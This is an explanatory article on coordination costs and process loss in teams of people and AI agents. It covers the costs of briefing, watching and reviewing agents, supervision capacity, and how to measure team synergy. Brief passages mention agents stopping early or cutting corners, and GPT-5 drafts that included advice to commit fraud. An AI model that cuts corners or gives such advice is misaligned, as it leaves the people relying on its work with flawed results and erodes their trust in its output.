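# Coordination costs and process losses in teams of humans and AI agents

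## What process loss is and how it applies to human-agent teams

Process loss is the gap between what a group produces and what it could produce if it used its members' abilities and knowledge as well as the task allows. Social psychologists developed the idea to explain why groups so often achieve less than their members' combined abilities would suggest. Part of the gap is coordination loss, which occurs when members duplicate contributions or time or combine them badly. The rest is motivation loss, which occurs when people try less hard in a group than they would alone. This breakdown also applies to human-agent teams, in which at least one person and one AI agent depend on each other's work on a shared task. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on files, websites or other software.

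### A session with a coding agent

In March 2026, ten experienced developers each spent up to two hours and 15 minutes adding features to an unfamiliar web application for golf competitions. They worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can edit files and run commands on its own. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) sorted all the session time into activities such as writing prompts, reading code and watching the agent. One developer, P08, spent 38.0% of the session watching the agent and 10.6% writing prompts, or about 51 and 14 minutes if the session ran to the time limit. Half of P08's prompts described how the interface should behave, a quarter passed on test results, and 42% gave the agent feedback or redirected it (a prompt could do more than one of these). At the end, the code passed 31 of 136 automated tests, so P08 was still on the second of six tasks.

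Some of this time belongs to the task itself, since a developer working alone would also have read the requirements, decided how each form should behave and run the tests. But the developer spent 51 minutes watching only because the agent was doing the typing. Putting decisions into words for the agent was also necessary only because the work was shared. This is communication overhead, meaning time spent on briefing, messaging and reporting instead of on the task. Repair is partly task work and partly coordination, because a solo developer also makes mistakes but can fix them without first finding out what another party did and explaining what is wrong with it.

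P08 could in principle have done something else while the agent ran. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company and found that few did this well. Participants could not predict whether a run would take seconds or an hour. Ten of the 12 often stayed to watch for errors, and one of them stopped an agent that was searching the wrong folder. But watching felt like wasted time, and those who left found their attention scattered when they came back.

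Waiting seems to have grown as agents took on longer runs. Becker, Rush and colleagues labelled screen recordings from early 2025 for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Developers who could use AI spent 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. The ten developers in the 2026 sessions watched their agent for about 19% of the time on average. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tools, tasks and categories.

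Project records can show how much human effort goes into correcting agents' mistakes. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) describes a piece of software that took about 65 hours of active work with agents. Of the 317 messages humans sent, 57 (18%) corrected an agent's mistake. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed coding-agent users and collected 67 answers about where they had lost time. Almost half named wrong or poor output, 21% named prompting and steering, and 18% named checking.

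All of these are costs of having two parties, but they don't by themselves establish a process loss. While P08 watched, the agent was writing code that might have taken P08 longer to write by hand. Nobody measured what either would have achieved alone, so the size of any loss is unknown.

### Potential and actual productivity

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the standard account in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*:

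actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) summarizes Steiner's view that productivity depends on the demands of the task, the members' resources and the process by which they use those resources. The demands and resources determine potential productivity, and any shortfall in the actual result comes from the process.

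Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) explain in *Group Performance and Leadership* that researchers work out a group's potential in two steps. They first measure how the members, or similar people, perform alone, then combine those results using a rule that depends on the task. Four people pulling a weight should manage four times what one person can, but four climbers on a rope would not be expected to reach the summit four times as fast.

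Steiner treated potential as a maximum that groups rarely reach, a view that *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* calls pessimistic. In 1975, Hackman and Morris added a term for process gains, to cover groups that do better than their members' solo results predict. The textbook chapter *Working Groups* gives the example of weaker members who try harder because they are working with others. Such a gain has to come from the members themselves. Coordination can only lower a group's performance relative to its potential, because the definition of potential already assumes that the group combines its members' contributions perfectly.

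### Reduced effort and poor coordination

The oldest figures come from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who tested workers pulling and pushing loads in the 1880s. For decades psychologists knew his results only from a short German summary, until Kravitz and Martin (1986) described the original article in *Ringelmann rediscovered*. One person pulled with a force of 63 kg on average, three together with 160 kg and eight together with 248 kg. Without any loss, three would have pulled with 189 kg and eight with 504 kg. Ringelmann blamed poor coordination, though he knew that motivation might play a part. His data could not separate the two, because pulling at slightly different moments and pulling half-heartedly both lower the measured force.

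Ingham's team used blindfolds and accomplices to separate coordination loss from reduced effort. Each student believed that up to five others were pulling behind him, but the accomplices only swayed the rope and grunted. Because the student was pulling alone, any drop in force had to come from reduced effort.

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, saw a weakness in this design. Students who were not pulling watched, so a student who thought he was pulling with fewer people also had a larger audience, and an audience can make people try harder. Their own experiment used shouting and kept the audience constant. Six male students at a time wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of people shouting, so none of them could hear himself or the others. On some trials, the instructions in one student's headphones led him to believe that he would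 shout with one other person or with the whole group. The other five heard that he would shout alone, and stayed quiet. Latané and his co-workers called this a pseudogroup.

The table shows output per person as a percentage of what people managed alone.

| Study | Group size | Real group | Believed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann, rope | 2 | 93 | – |
| | 3 | 85 | – |
| | 8 | 49 | – |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope | 2 | 91 | 90 |
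| | 3 | 82 | 85 |
| | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Latané and colleagues, shouting | 2 | 66 | 82 |
| | 6 | 36 | 74 |

Real groups of six shouted at 36% of their capacity, a loss of 64 percentage points. Reduced effort accounts for 26 of those points, because that much loss remained when students believed they were shouting in a group but were actually alone. The other 38 points are coordination loss, which arose because voices were out of time or aimed in different directions and sound waves cancelled each other. In pairs, reduced effort accounted for 18 points and coordination loss for 16. Latané and colleagues concluded that each source explains about half of the loss in shouting. In rope pulling, reduced effort seems to explain most of the loss. The figures for people who only believed they were pulling in a group do not support Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's view that the rope experiments mainly show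 poor coordination.

This drop in effort is now called social loafing, a term from the 1979 experiments. One explanation is that people get less reward for their own effort in a group than they would alone. If outsiders can measure only the group's total, and members expect equal shares of the reward, each of n members gets back 1/n of what his own effort adds, or one sixth in a group of six. Loafing should therefore shrink when somebody can see who contributed what. Shouting on command is very different from office work, but the paper also cites a 1977 study in which people reported less mental effort when they evaluated poems and editorials as one of several unidentifiable judges. The pseudogroup design can also be used with AI, because an experimenter can tell people that a machine is sharing their work when it is doing nothing.

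### Task types and what another member adds

Whether a further member helps depends on how the task combines contributions. Steiner distinguished several rules, and each gives a different prediction.

When a person and an agent transcribe handwritten index cards from separate boxes, the task is additive, meaning that the team's potential is the sum of what each member can do alone. Doubling the number of equally good members doubles the potential. Brainstorming is also additive, but a duplicate idea counts only once, so a second agent that produces the same ideas as the first adds nothing.

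In a disjunctive task, the team needs one right answer and has to choose it, as when an engineer and an agent each propose a cause for a website failure. The team's potential equals the performance of its best member, and each added member raises it by less. If each member has an independent 50% chance of finding the cause, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% for two members and 87.5% for three. A twenty-first member adds less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A team can also fail when one of its members has the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study in which American air crews solved a problem together. One crew in ten failed to adopt the solution when the pilot had found it beforehand, compared with a third when the gunner had, apparently because gunners ranked lowest. An engineer can similarly overrule a correct agent or defer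 to a wrong one.

The rule reverses in a conjunctive task, where every member has to succeed. For example, if a company releases software only after an agent has finished its tests and a named employee has read the changes, the release has to wait for the slower of the two. The weakest member sets the team's potential, so a larger team is more likely to include someone who holds it back. If each member independently has a 90% chance of doing their part correctly, a team of two succeeds 81% of the time, a team of four 66% and a team of eight 43%.

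Whichever of these rules a task follows, it can also be divisible, meaning that it splits into parts that different members can take on. One person might interview a restaurant owner about what the new website should contain while an agent builds the pages. Adding a member to a divisible task raises the team's potential if the new member suits some part better than anyone else does, or if a part can go ahead in parallel. Division also reduces the effect of the conjunctive rule, since the team can keep its weakest member away from the hardest part. However, division creates handovers, and the order of the parts can limit its benefits. In the golf application, developers had to pass every test for one task before starting the next, so a second agent could not have helped P08 with the four later tasks.

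### Counting the pairs

As a team grows, the number of pairs of members who may need to agree on something grows faster than the number of members. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Doubling a team from four to eight members therefore increases the number of pairs nearly fivefold, from six to 28.

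Steiner used this count to explain Ringelmann's results. The three pullers, who formed three pairs, fell 29 kg short of their potential, and the eight, who formed 28 pairs, fell 256 kg short. In both groups, the loss was between 9 and 10 kg per pair. At 9 kg per pair, the eighth puller adds 63 kg of strength but also seven new pairs, which reduce the total pull by 63 kg, so the group gains nothing. The fit is striking but is probably weak evidence about groups in general. In the 1974 repetition, the loss per person levelled off after the third member, and much of it came from reduced effort, which has no obvious connection with the number of pairs.

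Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, applied the same formula to software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who are already behind, someone has to divide the work again, and the number of links increases. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying. His rule fits projects whose parts depend heavily on each other, so it would not apply to the boxes of index cards.

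The formula also assumes that everybody talks to everybody. In a hierarchy where each member deals only with one coordinator, a team of n needs n − 1 links, which is three for four members and seven for eight. But a message between two ordinary members now takes two steps, and the coordinator may delay or garble it. The coordinator also has to handle every link. When one person directs seven agents, the team is therefore limited by how much that person can read and answer.

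### When a member is an AI agent

Steiner was writing about people. Some of the losses he described change when a team includes AI agents, while others stay the same. An agent does not tire or take offence when its work is repeatedly rejected. It has no share of a reward to weigh against its effort, so the 1/n argument applies only to the human members. An agent may still stop early or cut corners, but giving it more credit or making the team more close-knit will not prevent that.

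Agents also act quickly. In the process-modeling project, the developer sent 374 messages, including duplicates, and the agent took 10,328 tool actions, about 28 per message. Hardly anyone could follow each step at that rate. The person still has to wait, though. On standard web tasks in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), the agent ran for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person intervened for 23.9 seconds.

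An operator can copy an agent and give the copy the same written brief, which nearly eliminates the training effort Brooks described. The need to communicate remains, since two agents that edit the same file still have to agree about it. Copies may also fail on the same problems, which weakens the case for using several of them on a disjunctive task. If three copies each solve the same half of all problems, together they solve no more than one copy would.

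Agents often lack context. The developers in the early-2025 recordings said that AI tools missed unwritten knowledge about their projects, which were ten years old on average. More capable agents have not removed the problem. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with agents about the most serious difficulty in each task. In 76% of 588 tasks, a human intervention got the work moving again, while the agent recovered on its own in 23%. People rarely took over, and their help was about eighteen times more likely to change what the agent knew than who did the work. This suggests that briefing agents will remain a burden on such teams, though the data are people's recollections and cover only tasks in which something had gone wrong.

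An agent also cannot bear responsibility. Nobody can dismiss, fine or sue it, so a person has to answer for the result and needs to understand the work well enough to do so. Another participant in the golf study, P06, watched the agent for only 11.7% of the session and passed 112 tests, far more than P08. When asked to explain the solution, P06 replied, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." P08 could explain both the process and the solution well. P06's team did much better on output, but P06 could hardly have vouched for the code. The review cost is the time people spend checking an agent's work and deciding whether to accept it. A team that skips this review can look more productive than it is.

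### The word "teammate"

Some people object to calling an AI agent a teammate. They argue that a teammate shares the team's goal, has obligations to the other members and can let them down, whereas an agent is a product that one company sells and another can switch off. The word may also lead people to trust an agent as they would a colleague, or to lose sight of who is accountable.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee in the United States, defends the word "team". It defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a particular goal. On this view, a teammate need not be human or resemble one, and people and dogs make good teams. The committee accepts part of the objection to the word, because it considers human-like features in AI systems misleading. Its definition is weakest on responsibilities,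 because people can assign duties to an agent but cannot hold it accountable for them.

Steiner's equation applies to any group whose members depend on each other, provided there is a figure for what each can do alone. An agent differs from an ordinary tool on the second condition. A spreadsheet produces nothing without its user, so the only useful comparison is with the user working unaided, and a team that outperforms the unaided person achieves augmentation. Many agents can now finish the whole task by themselves, so a team that includes one achieves synergy only if it outperforms both the agent and the person working alone.

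## Theory: when adding a human or an agent is worth the cost

A mixed team is worth forming when its members gain more from each other than they lose by working together. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, write this as a subtraction:

U = CA − CD

U is the team's utility. CA, the collaboration advantage, compares the team's performance with that of its best member. CD, the collaboration disadvantage, is never negative and covers communication overhead, such as the computing used for messages, and the extra mental load on the human members. A positive U therefore means that the team achieves synergy and that the gain exceeds the collaboration disadvantage.

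Emami and colleagues call this a toy model. They expect the cost to outweigh the advantage where software can check an agent's results automatically or where training data is plentiful, as in predicting protein structures. They see more potential for an advantage in long, open-ended projects whose results an experienced scientist can judge quickly.

### Counting overhead only once

This formula makes it easy to count the same loss twice. Suppose an agent alone produces ten usable reports a day and its human colleague four. Together they produce 12, and they would have produced 15 if briefing and checking had taken no time. The team's advantage over its best member is two reports, which already accounts for the lost time. Subtracting the three missing reports as well gives −1, which wrongly implies that the team produces less than the agent alone.

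One way to avoid this is to start from the team's potential productivity. The advantage is then 15 − 10 = 5, and subtracting the loss of three leaves two, in line with Steiner's equation. Alternatively, CA can stay at the measured two reports while CD covers only costs that the report count doesn't capture, such as the bill for computing or a person's exhaustion. Which costs belong in CD therefore depends on how performance is measured. The hours spent on briefing belong there if performance means the quality of a scientific paper, however long it took, but not if it means papers per month. Emami and colleagues leave the measure open, so anyone who applies the formula has to choose one first. The mistake is easy to make. Lijo (2026) admits in *Counting the Bandages* that an earlier metric of his added the cost of redoing failed work to completion times that already included it.

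The formula is also unsuitable for ranking different teams, because it compares each team with its own best member. Suppose a person scores 50 on some task, an agent 80, a mixed team 85 and two such people together 60. If coordination costs are zero, U is 5 for the mixed team and 10 for the two people, even though the mixed team scores 25 points higher. A manager choosing between them should compare each team's total output minus its costs.

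### Delegating a one-hour task

The following illustration uses invented figures. A task takes a person 60 minutes. Briefing an agent takes five minutes and reviewing its work takes ten. The agent succeeds with probability p. The review catches every failure, and the person then does the whole task by hand. If the person can do something else while the agent runs, the expected time is

15 + 60(1 − p) minutes.

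At p = 0.7 this comes to 15 + 18 = 33 minutes. Delegation breaks even with working alone at p = 0.25, so an agent that fails most of the time can still save time on an hour's work. In general, the agent's success rate has to exceed the overhead divided by the time the task takes by hand. With the same 15 minutes of overhead, a 20-minute task needs a success rate above 75%, so short jobs are often not worth handing over.

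In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made almost the same calculation for 220 professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, by their own estimates, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The break-even success rate was therefore about 27%. GPT-4o produced better work than the human expert 12.5% of the time, so experts using it would have worked at 0.87 times their normal speed. GPT-5 did so 39% of the time, which would have made them 1.12 times as fast, although the model finished its drafts 90 times as fast as a person.

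Both models are now old, but review time also limits the speedup from better ones. In the illustration, even a perfect agent leaves 15 minutes of human work, so people can work at most four times as fast. Lijo uses the GDPval figures to calculate a maximum speedup of 3.6 times for GPT-5. The calculation lowers this figure by counting every draft that graders liked less than the expert's as a failure. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's failures, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to write the brief, which raises the figure.

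Instead of redoing a failed task, the person could send it back to the agent. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a model of how firms automate work, the worker retries until an attempt succeeds. The average total time is then the time per attempt divided by p. If each attempt costs 15 minutes, the expected time at p = 0.7 falls from 33 minutes to about 21, while the break-even point stays at 0.25. This assumes that the chance of success stays the same after a failure, but an agent that failed because it misunderstood a company's accounts may well fail again. And if p is below the break-even point, retrying takes longer on average than redoing the task by hand. In the GDPval calculation, unlimited retries reduced the speed with GPT-4o from 0.87 to 0.46 times that of an expert working alone.

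A single review can also cover several steps. Suppose a job has three steps that each take ten minutes to check, the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and failed work is redone and checked again. Checking after every step takes 3 × 10/0.9 = 33 minutes on average. Checking only the final result takes 10/0.9³ = 14 minutes, if it is as quick to check as a single step. If the agent gets each step right only half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only the final result takes 80, because only one complete run in eight succeeds.

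### When review stops paying

So far the comparison has been with a person working alone, but synergy also depends on the comparison with the agent. If the person contributes nothing but a check of the agent's work, that check has to be worth its cost. Review pays if

(1 − p) × d × S > cost of review,

where 1 − p is the chance that the agent made an error, d is the share of errors that the review catches and S is the saving from each error caught. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a condition of this form. Their version of S is the value of getting the task right instead of wrong, multiplied by the chance that the worker then succeeds, minus the cost of redoing the task.

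Suppose a ten-minute review catches half of an agent's errors and saves 1,000 minutes for each one it catches. If the agent is correct with probability p = 0.9, the review saves an average of 50 minutes per task, but at p = 0.99 it saves only five. Above p = 0.98, the review takes more time than it saves, so adding the reviewer makes the team less productive than the agent alone.

A larger possible harm reverses this. If catching an error saves 10,000 minutes, review at p = 0.99 saves 50 minutes per task and remains worthwhile until p reaches 0.998. Rare disasters have the same effect. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval tasks catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speed calculation leaves out the harm from such mistakes. If 3% of errors each waste 100,000 minutes and the rest waste 1,000, the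 average is 3,970, and at p = 0.99 a ten-minute review saves about 20 minutes. This estimate holds only if reviewers catch disasters as often as ordinary errors.

Often nobody can quantify the harm from an error, so Lijo suggests working out how large it would have to be to change the decision. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if the harm from each error is equivalent to losing less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes of work. A manager may not know the exact harm but can often tell whether it is better or worse than losing ten hours.

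Whether review is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose an error wastes 1,000 minutes, of which the employee who used the agent loses only 100 and colleagues or customers lose the rest. Above p = 0.8, review takes more of the employee's time than it saves them. At p = 0.9, the employee therefore gains by skipping a check that would have saved a net 40 minutes across everyone affected. Huang and colleagues show that rational workers can behave this way even without misplaced trust in the AI. A tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can also separate a worker who checks the agent's output from one who accepts everything.

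These examples fix the length of the review, but a real reviewer can decide when to stop. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile if the agent makes errors in more than 0.85% of tasks. The optimal checking time is about 12 minutes if the error rate is 10% and less than one minute if it is 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of tasks end up with an undetected error, because the reviewer checks less as the agent improves. As long as the error rate stays above 0.85%, a better agent therefore saves time but doesn't improve quality. This result is only approximate if the reviewer stops at the first error found, and it doesn't hold for some other detection curves.

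All of this assumes that someone knows the error rate. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks a 10% error rate is 1% appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this with an AI model that checked briefs for wrong figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The test shows little about people, especially since the model's instructions stated the costs.

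To conclude with 95% confidence that an agent fails on less than 2% of tasks, a team has to check 149 tasks and find no failures. For a limit of 0.2%, it has to check about 1,500. Higher-stakes work needs a lower limit, so the team has to review every task for longer before it can justify stopping.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Briefing and review also limit how many agents a person can run at once. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as the time a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the time an operator then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots that one person can handle is known as fan-out:

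fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works unattended for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. After attending to one agent, the person can spend five minutes on each of the other four before the first needs attention again.

This schedule keeps the person busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the example takes up a fifth of the person's time, so to stay below 70% the person can supervise at most three agents.

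An agent may also have to wait for help, either because another agent needs it at the same moment or because the person hasn't noticed that the agent has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. They tested the effect in a simulation where one operator supervised four military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that needed help only in exceptional cases, the predicted capacity fell by 36%.

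Switching to another robot lengthens the interaction because the operator first has to choose the robot and work out what it is doing. Olsen and Goodrich expect both steps to take longer as the number of robots grows. If switching adds three minutes in the example and waiting adds two, capacity drops from five agents to 20/(8 + 2) + 1 = 3.

Neglect time depends partly on trust. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting simulated robots run until they reached a goal or got stuck. Real users stepped in sooner, because they saw a problem coming or doubted the robot's ability. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people could manage.

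Developers who run several coding agents also keep the number low. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 of them and found that running three agents at a time was most common, although one developer had given small, separate jobs to 20. The researchers then gave 16 developers planning and monitoring tools, including a dashboard that showed which agents were waiting for input. Participants supervised about one more agent at peak and completed 63% more tasks per unit of time, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tools apparently made it easier to notice a waiting agent and switch to it, but not to judge its work.

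Greater autonomy raises the limit only if the attention each run needs grows more slowly than the length of the run. An agent that works for two hours and then needs five minutes of attention gives a fan-out of 25. If those two hours of work take half an hour to review, the fan-out falls back to five.

Agents can also delay each other by asking questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents waiting for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either could search existing records instead, but that takes time and may turn up nothing. An agent with other work may be better off asking early, since the answer can arrive while it works. But each question can delay the answer to another, so no rule that treats each agent separately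 gives the best result.

Wang and colleagues devised a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost on average 18% to 31% less than three standard rules for when to ask people. They assume that a central controller knows how likely each search is to succeed and that people always answer correctly. They also assume that agents recognize when information is missing, but the agent Emami and colleagues tested hardly ever asked for help unless its instructions required it.

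### The slowest stage

A person who can supervise five agents won't necessarily finish five times as much work, because people often still have to combine what the agents produce, approve it and release it to customers. Any of these stages can be a weak link, a stage that limits total output however much the others improve. Conjunctive tasks, such as a software release that waits for the slower of two checks, are the extreme case.

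Most work is less rigid than this. Economists describe the cases in between with a constant-elasticity production function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, apply the function to software production, where each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort. If the agent's stage produces A times as much as before and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output is multiplied by

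[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight θ measures how much output initially depends on the agent's stage. With equal weights, θ is 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 from GitHub data, which makes ρ equal to −3. If the agent's stage doubles its output, the result is (0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) = 1.21, a gain of 21%. As A grows without limit, A⁻³ shrinks to zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, a gain of about 26%. The first doubling therefore provides most of the gain possible from increasing the agent's output.

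The next table shows how strongly the increase in final output depends on the elasticity, with equal weights and unchanged human effort.

| Elasticity | Agent's stage doubles | Agent's stage grows tenfold | Agent's stage grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | no limit |
| 2 | 46% | 333% | no limit |

With several human stages in a row, the gain shrinks at each one. A 21% increase becomes about 9% after a second stage with the same weights and elasticity. An AI tool that doubled output one stage later would add the full 21%. Moving agents into later stages can therefore help more than speeding up a stage where they already do the work.

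The limit also rises with the capacity of the human stage. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort fixed to keep the math manageable, but acknowledge that developers would in practice move their time to where it is most useful. If people use the hours they save on coding to review code, or if better code takes half as long to review, the human stage can handle twice as much, and the limit doubles from 1.26 to 2.52 times the original output. A higher elasticity would also help, as the table shows, but it requires work in which plentiful agent output can make up for scarce human attention.

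Automating every remaining stage would remove the ceiling, because no work would have to wait for a person, but it would also remove human review. That makes sense only where errors are so rare, or do so little harm, that review is no longer worth the effort.

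## How losses are measured and what pooled experiments find

To find out whether a team is worthwhile, a study has to measure the person alone, the agent alone and the two together on the same work. Many studies don't measure the agent alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who diagnosed cases with their usual resources scored 75% on average. Those who worked with a custom GPT system scored 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if the clinician did. The AI alone scored 90%, so there was no sign that the clinicians made its diagnoses more accurate. Without that last measurement, the teams would have looked like a clear success.

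A study that doesn't test the AI alone can also make a useful AI look useless. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, only slightly above the 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

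Leaving out the human baseline is just as misleading. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people edited summaries drafted by an AI. On a seven-point scale, the AI's drafts scored 4.7, the edited versions 5.5, and summaries people wrote without the AI 5.8. Without that last score, the experiment would show only that editing improved the drafts, and not that people did better working alone.

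### A worked example

Suppose a person and an agent separately answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The human scores 70 and the agent 80. A perfect selector, who always picks the right answer if either of them has it, scores 90, which is the sum of 60 points where both are right, 10 where only the human is, and 20 where only the agent is. This is the team's potential on a disjunctive task, where one right answer is enough.

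Suppose the two work together and score 76. They score six points higher than the human alone, which is augmentation, and four points lower than the agent alone, so synergy is −4. The process loss is 90 − 76 = 14 points.

If the team keeps the 60 answers that both got right and misses the ten that neither knew, its other 16 correct answers come from the 30 questions on which only one of them was right. If it accepts 12 of the agent's 20 correct answers on those questions and keeps four of the human's ten, it has corrected four of the agent's mistakes and rejected eight of its correct answers, which gives the −4. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove more generally that synergy depends on how well each side corrects the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which people correct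 an AI less when it is much more accurate than they are.

The team would also score 76 if it followed the agent on a random 60% of disagreements. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tests for this by adding the share of correct human answers that people kept to the share of correct AI answers that they adopted. Anyone who chooses without regard to who is right gets a sum of 1, and a perfect selector gets 2. The team in the example gets 4/10 + 12/20 = 1, so it shows no ability to tell good answers from bad ones. People in Riedl and Weidmann's data reached 1.47. With that sum, split evenly between the two shares, the team would score about 82 and achieve synergy.

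This test requires people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Many experiments skip that step, so their overall scores cannot show whether a team lost points by trusting the AI too much or too little.

### Perfect selection in real data

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, made this calculation for 952 questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Riedl and Weidmann made it for three tasks from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent, and synergy and process loss in percentage points.

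| Task | Human | AI | Team | Selector | Synergy | Process loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | 49.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 77.8 | +0.4 | 8.5 |
| Book reviews | 87.7 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 96.9 | +3.5 | 5.7 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 97.8 | +4.9 | 8.9 |
| Logic questions | 58.2 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 85.5 | +4.3 | 16.2 |

A team can achieve synergy and still have a large process loss. On the logic questions, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but they got only 21% of the extra gain that perfect selection would have brought. They did 24.7 points better than unaided people where the AI was right and 14.2 points worse where it was wrong. Across the three tasks, the AI was wrong on 23 questions, and people with AI did worse than people without it on all 23.

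In the "team" that answered the mixed questions, people and the AI, GPT-5-mini, worked separately without communicating, and a computer then chose between their answers by how confident each was. On 8.9% of the questions, the humans were right and the AI was wrong, and the best rule for choosing captured 0.4 percentage points of that. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so comparing confidence could not show when to prefer the human answer. Even the 0.4 points may be due to chance, since Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect that small.

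Perfect selection overstates what a team can do when people can guess. Suppose a coin toss replaces the human on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the agent again scores 80. The coin is right on about ten of the agent's 20 mistakes, so the perfect selector again scores about 90. No real team could have avoided the apparent process loss of ten points. The book and beer reviews had only two possible answers, so guessing probably accounts for part of the loss in those rows.

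It can also understate potential, because two parties who talk may find an answer that neither had. Riedl and Weidmann looked for this in data from 667 people who answered math, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong alone, pairs scored 4.6 points higher than if they had always deferred to the more accurate partner. On the same questions, people who were unusually good at working with AI beat the perfect selector by 7.0 points, although the uncertainty interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5. These would be process gains of the kind Hackman and Morris added to Steiner's equation.

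### Separating coordination from effort

The process loss of 14 points could come from bad choices between answers or from a person who tried less hard because an agent was also working. Separating the two takes four conditions:

1. The human works alone.
2. The agent works alone.
3. The human believes that an agent is answering the same questions for a joint score, but there is no agent.
4. The human and the agent really work together.

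The third condition is based on the pseudogroups that Latané and colleagues used to isolate reduced effort in shouting. An experimenter would randomly assign people to the human conditions, pay them on the same terms and give them the same questions.

Suppose that people in the third condition score 66 instead of 70. Reduced effort may explain fewer than four points of the team's 14-point loss, because the agent may also have had some of the correct answers that people lost. If it had two of the four, the perfect selector's score drops only from 90 to 88. Reduced effort then explains two points of the team's loss, and the other 12 are coordination loss.

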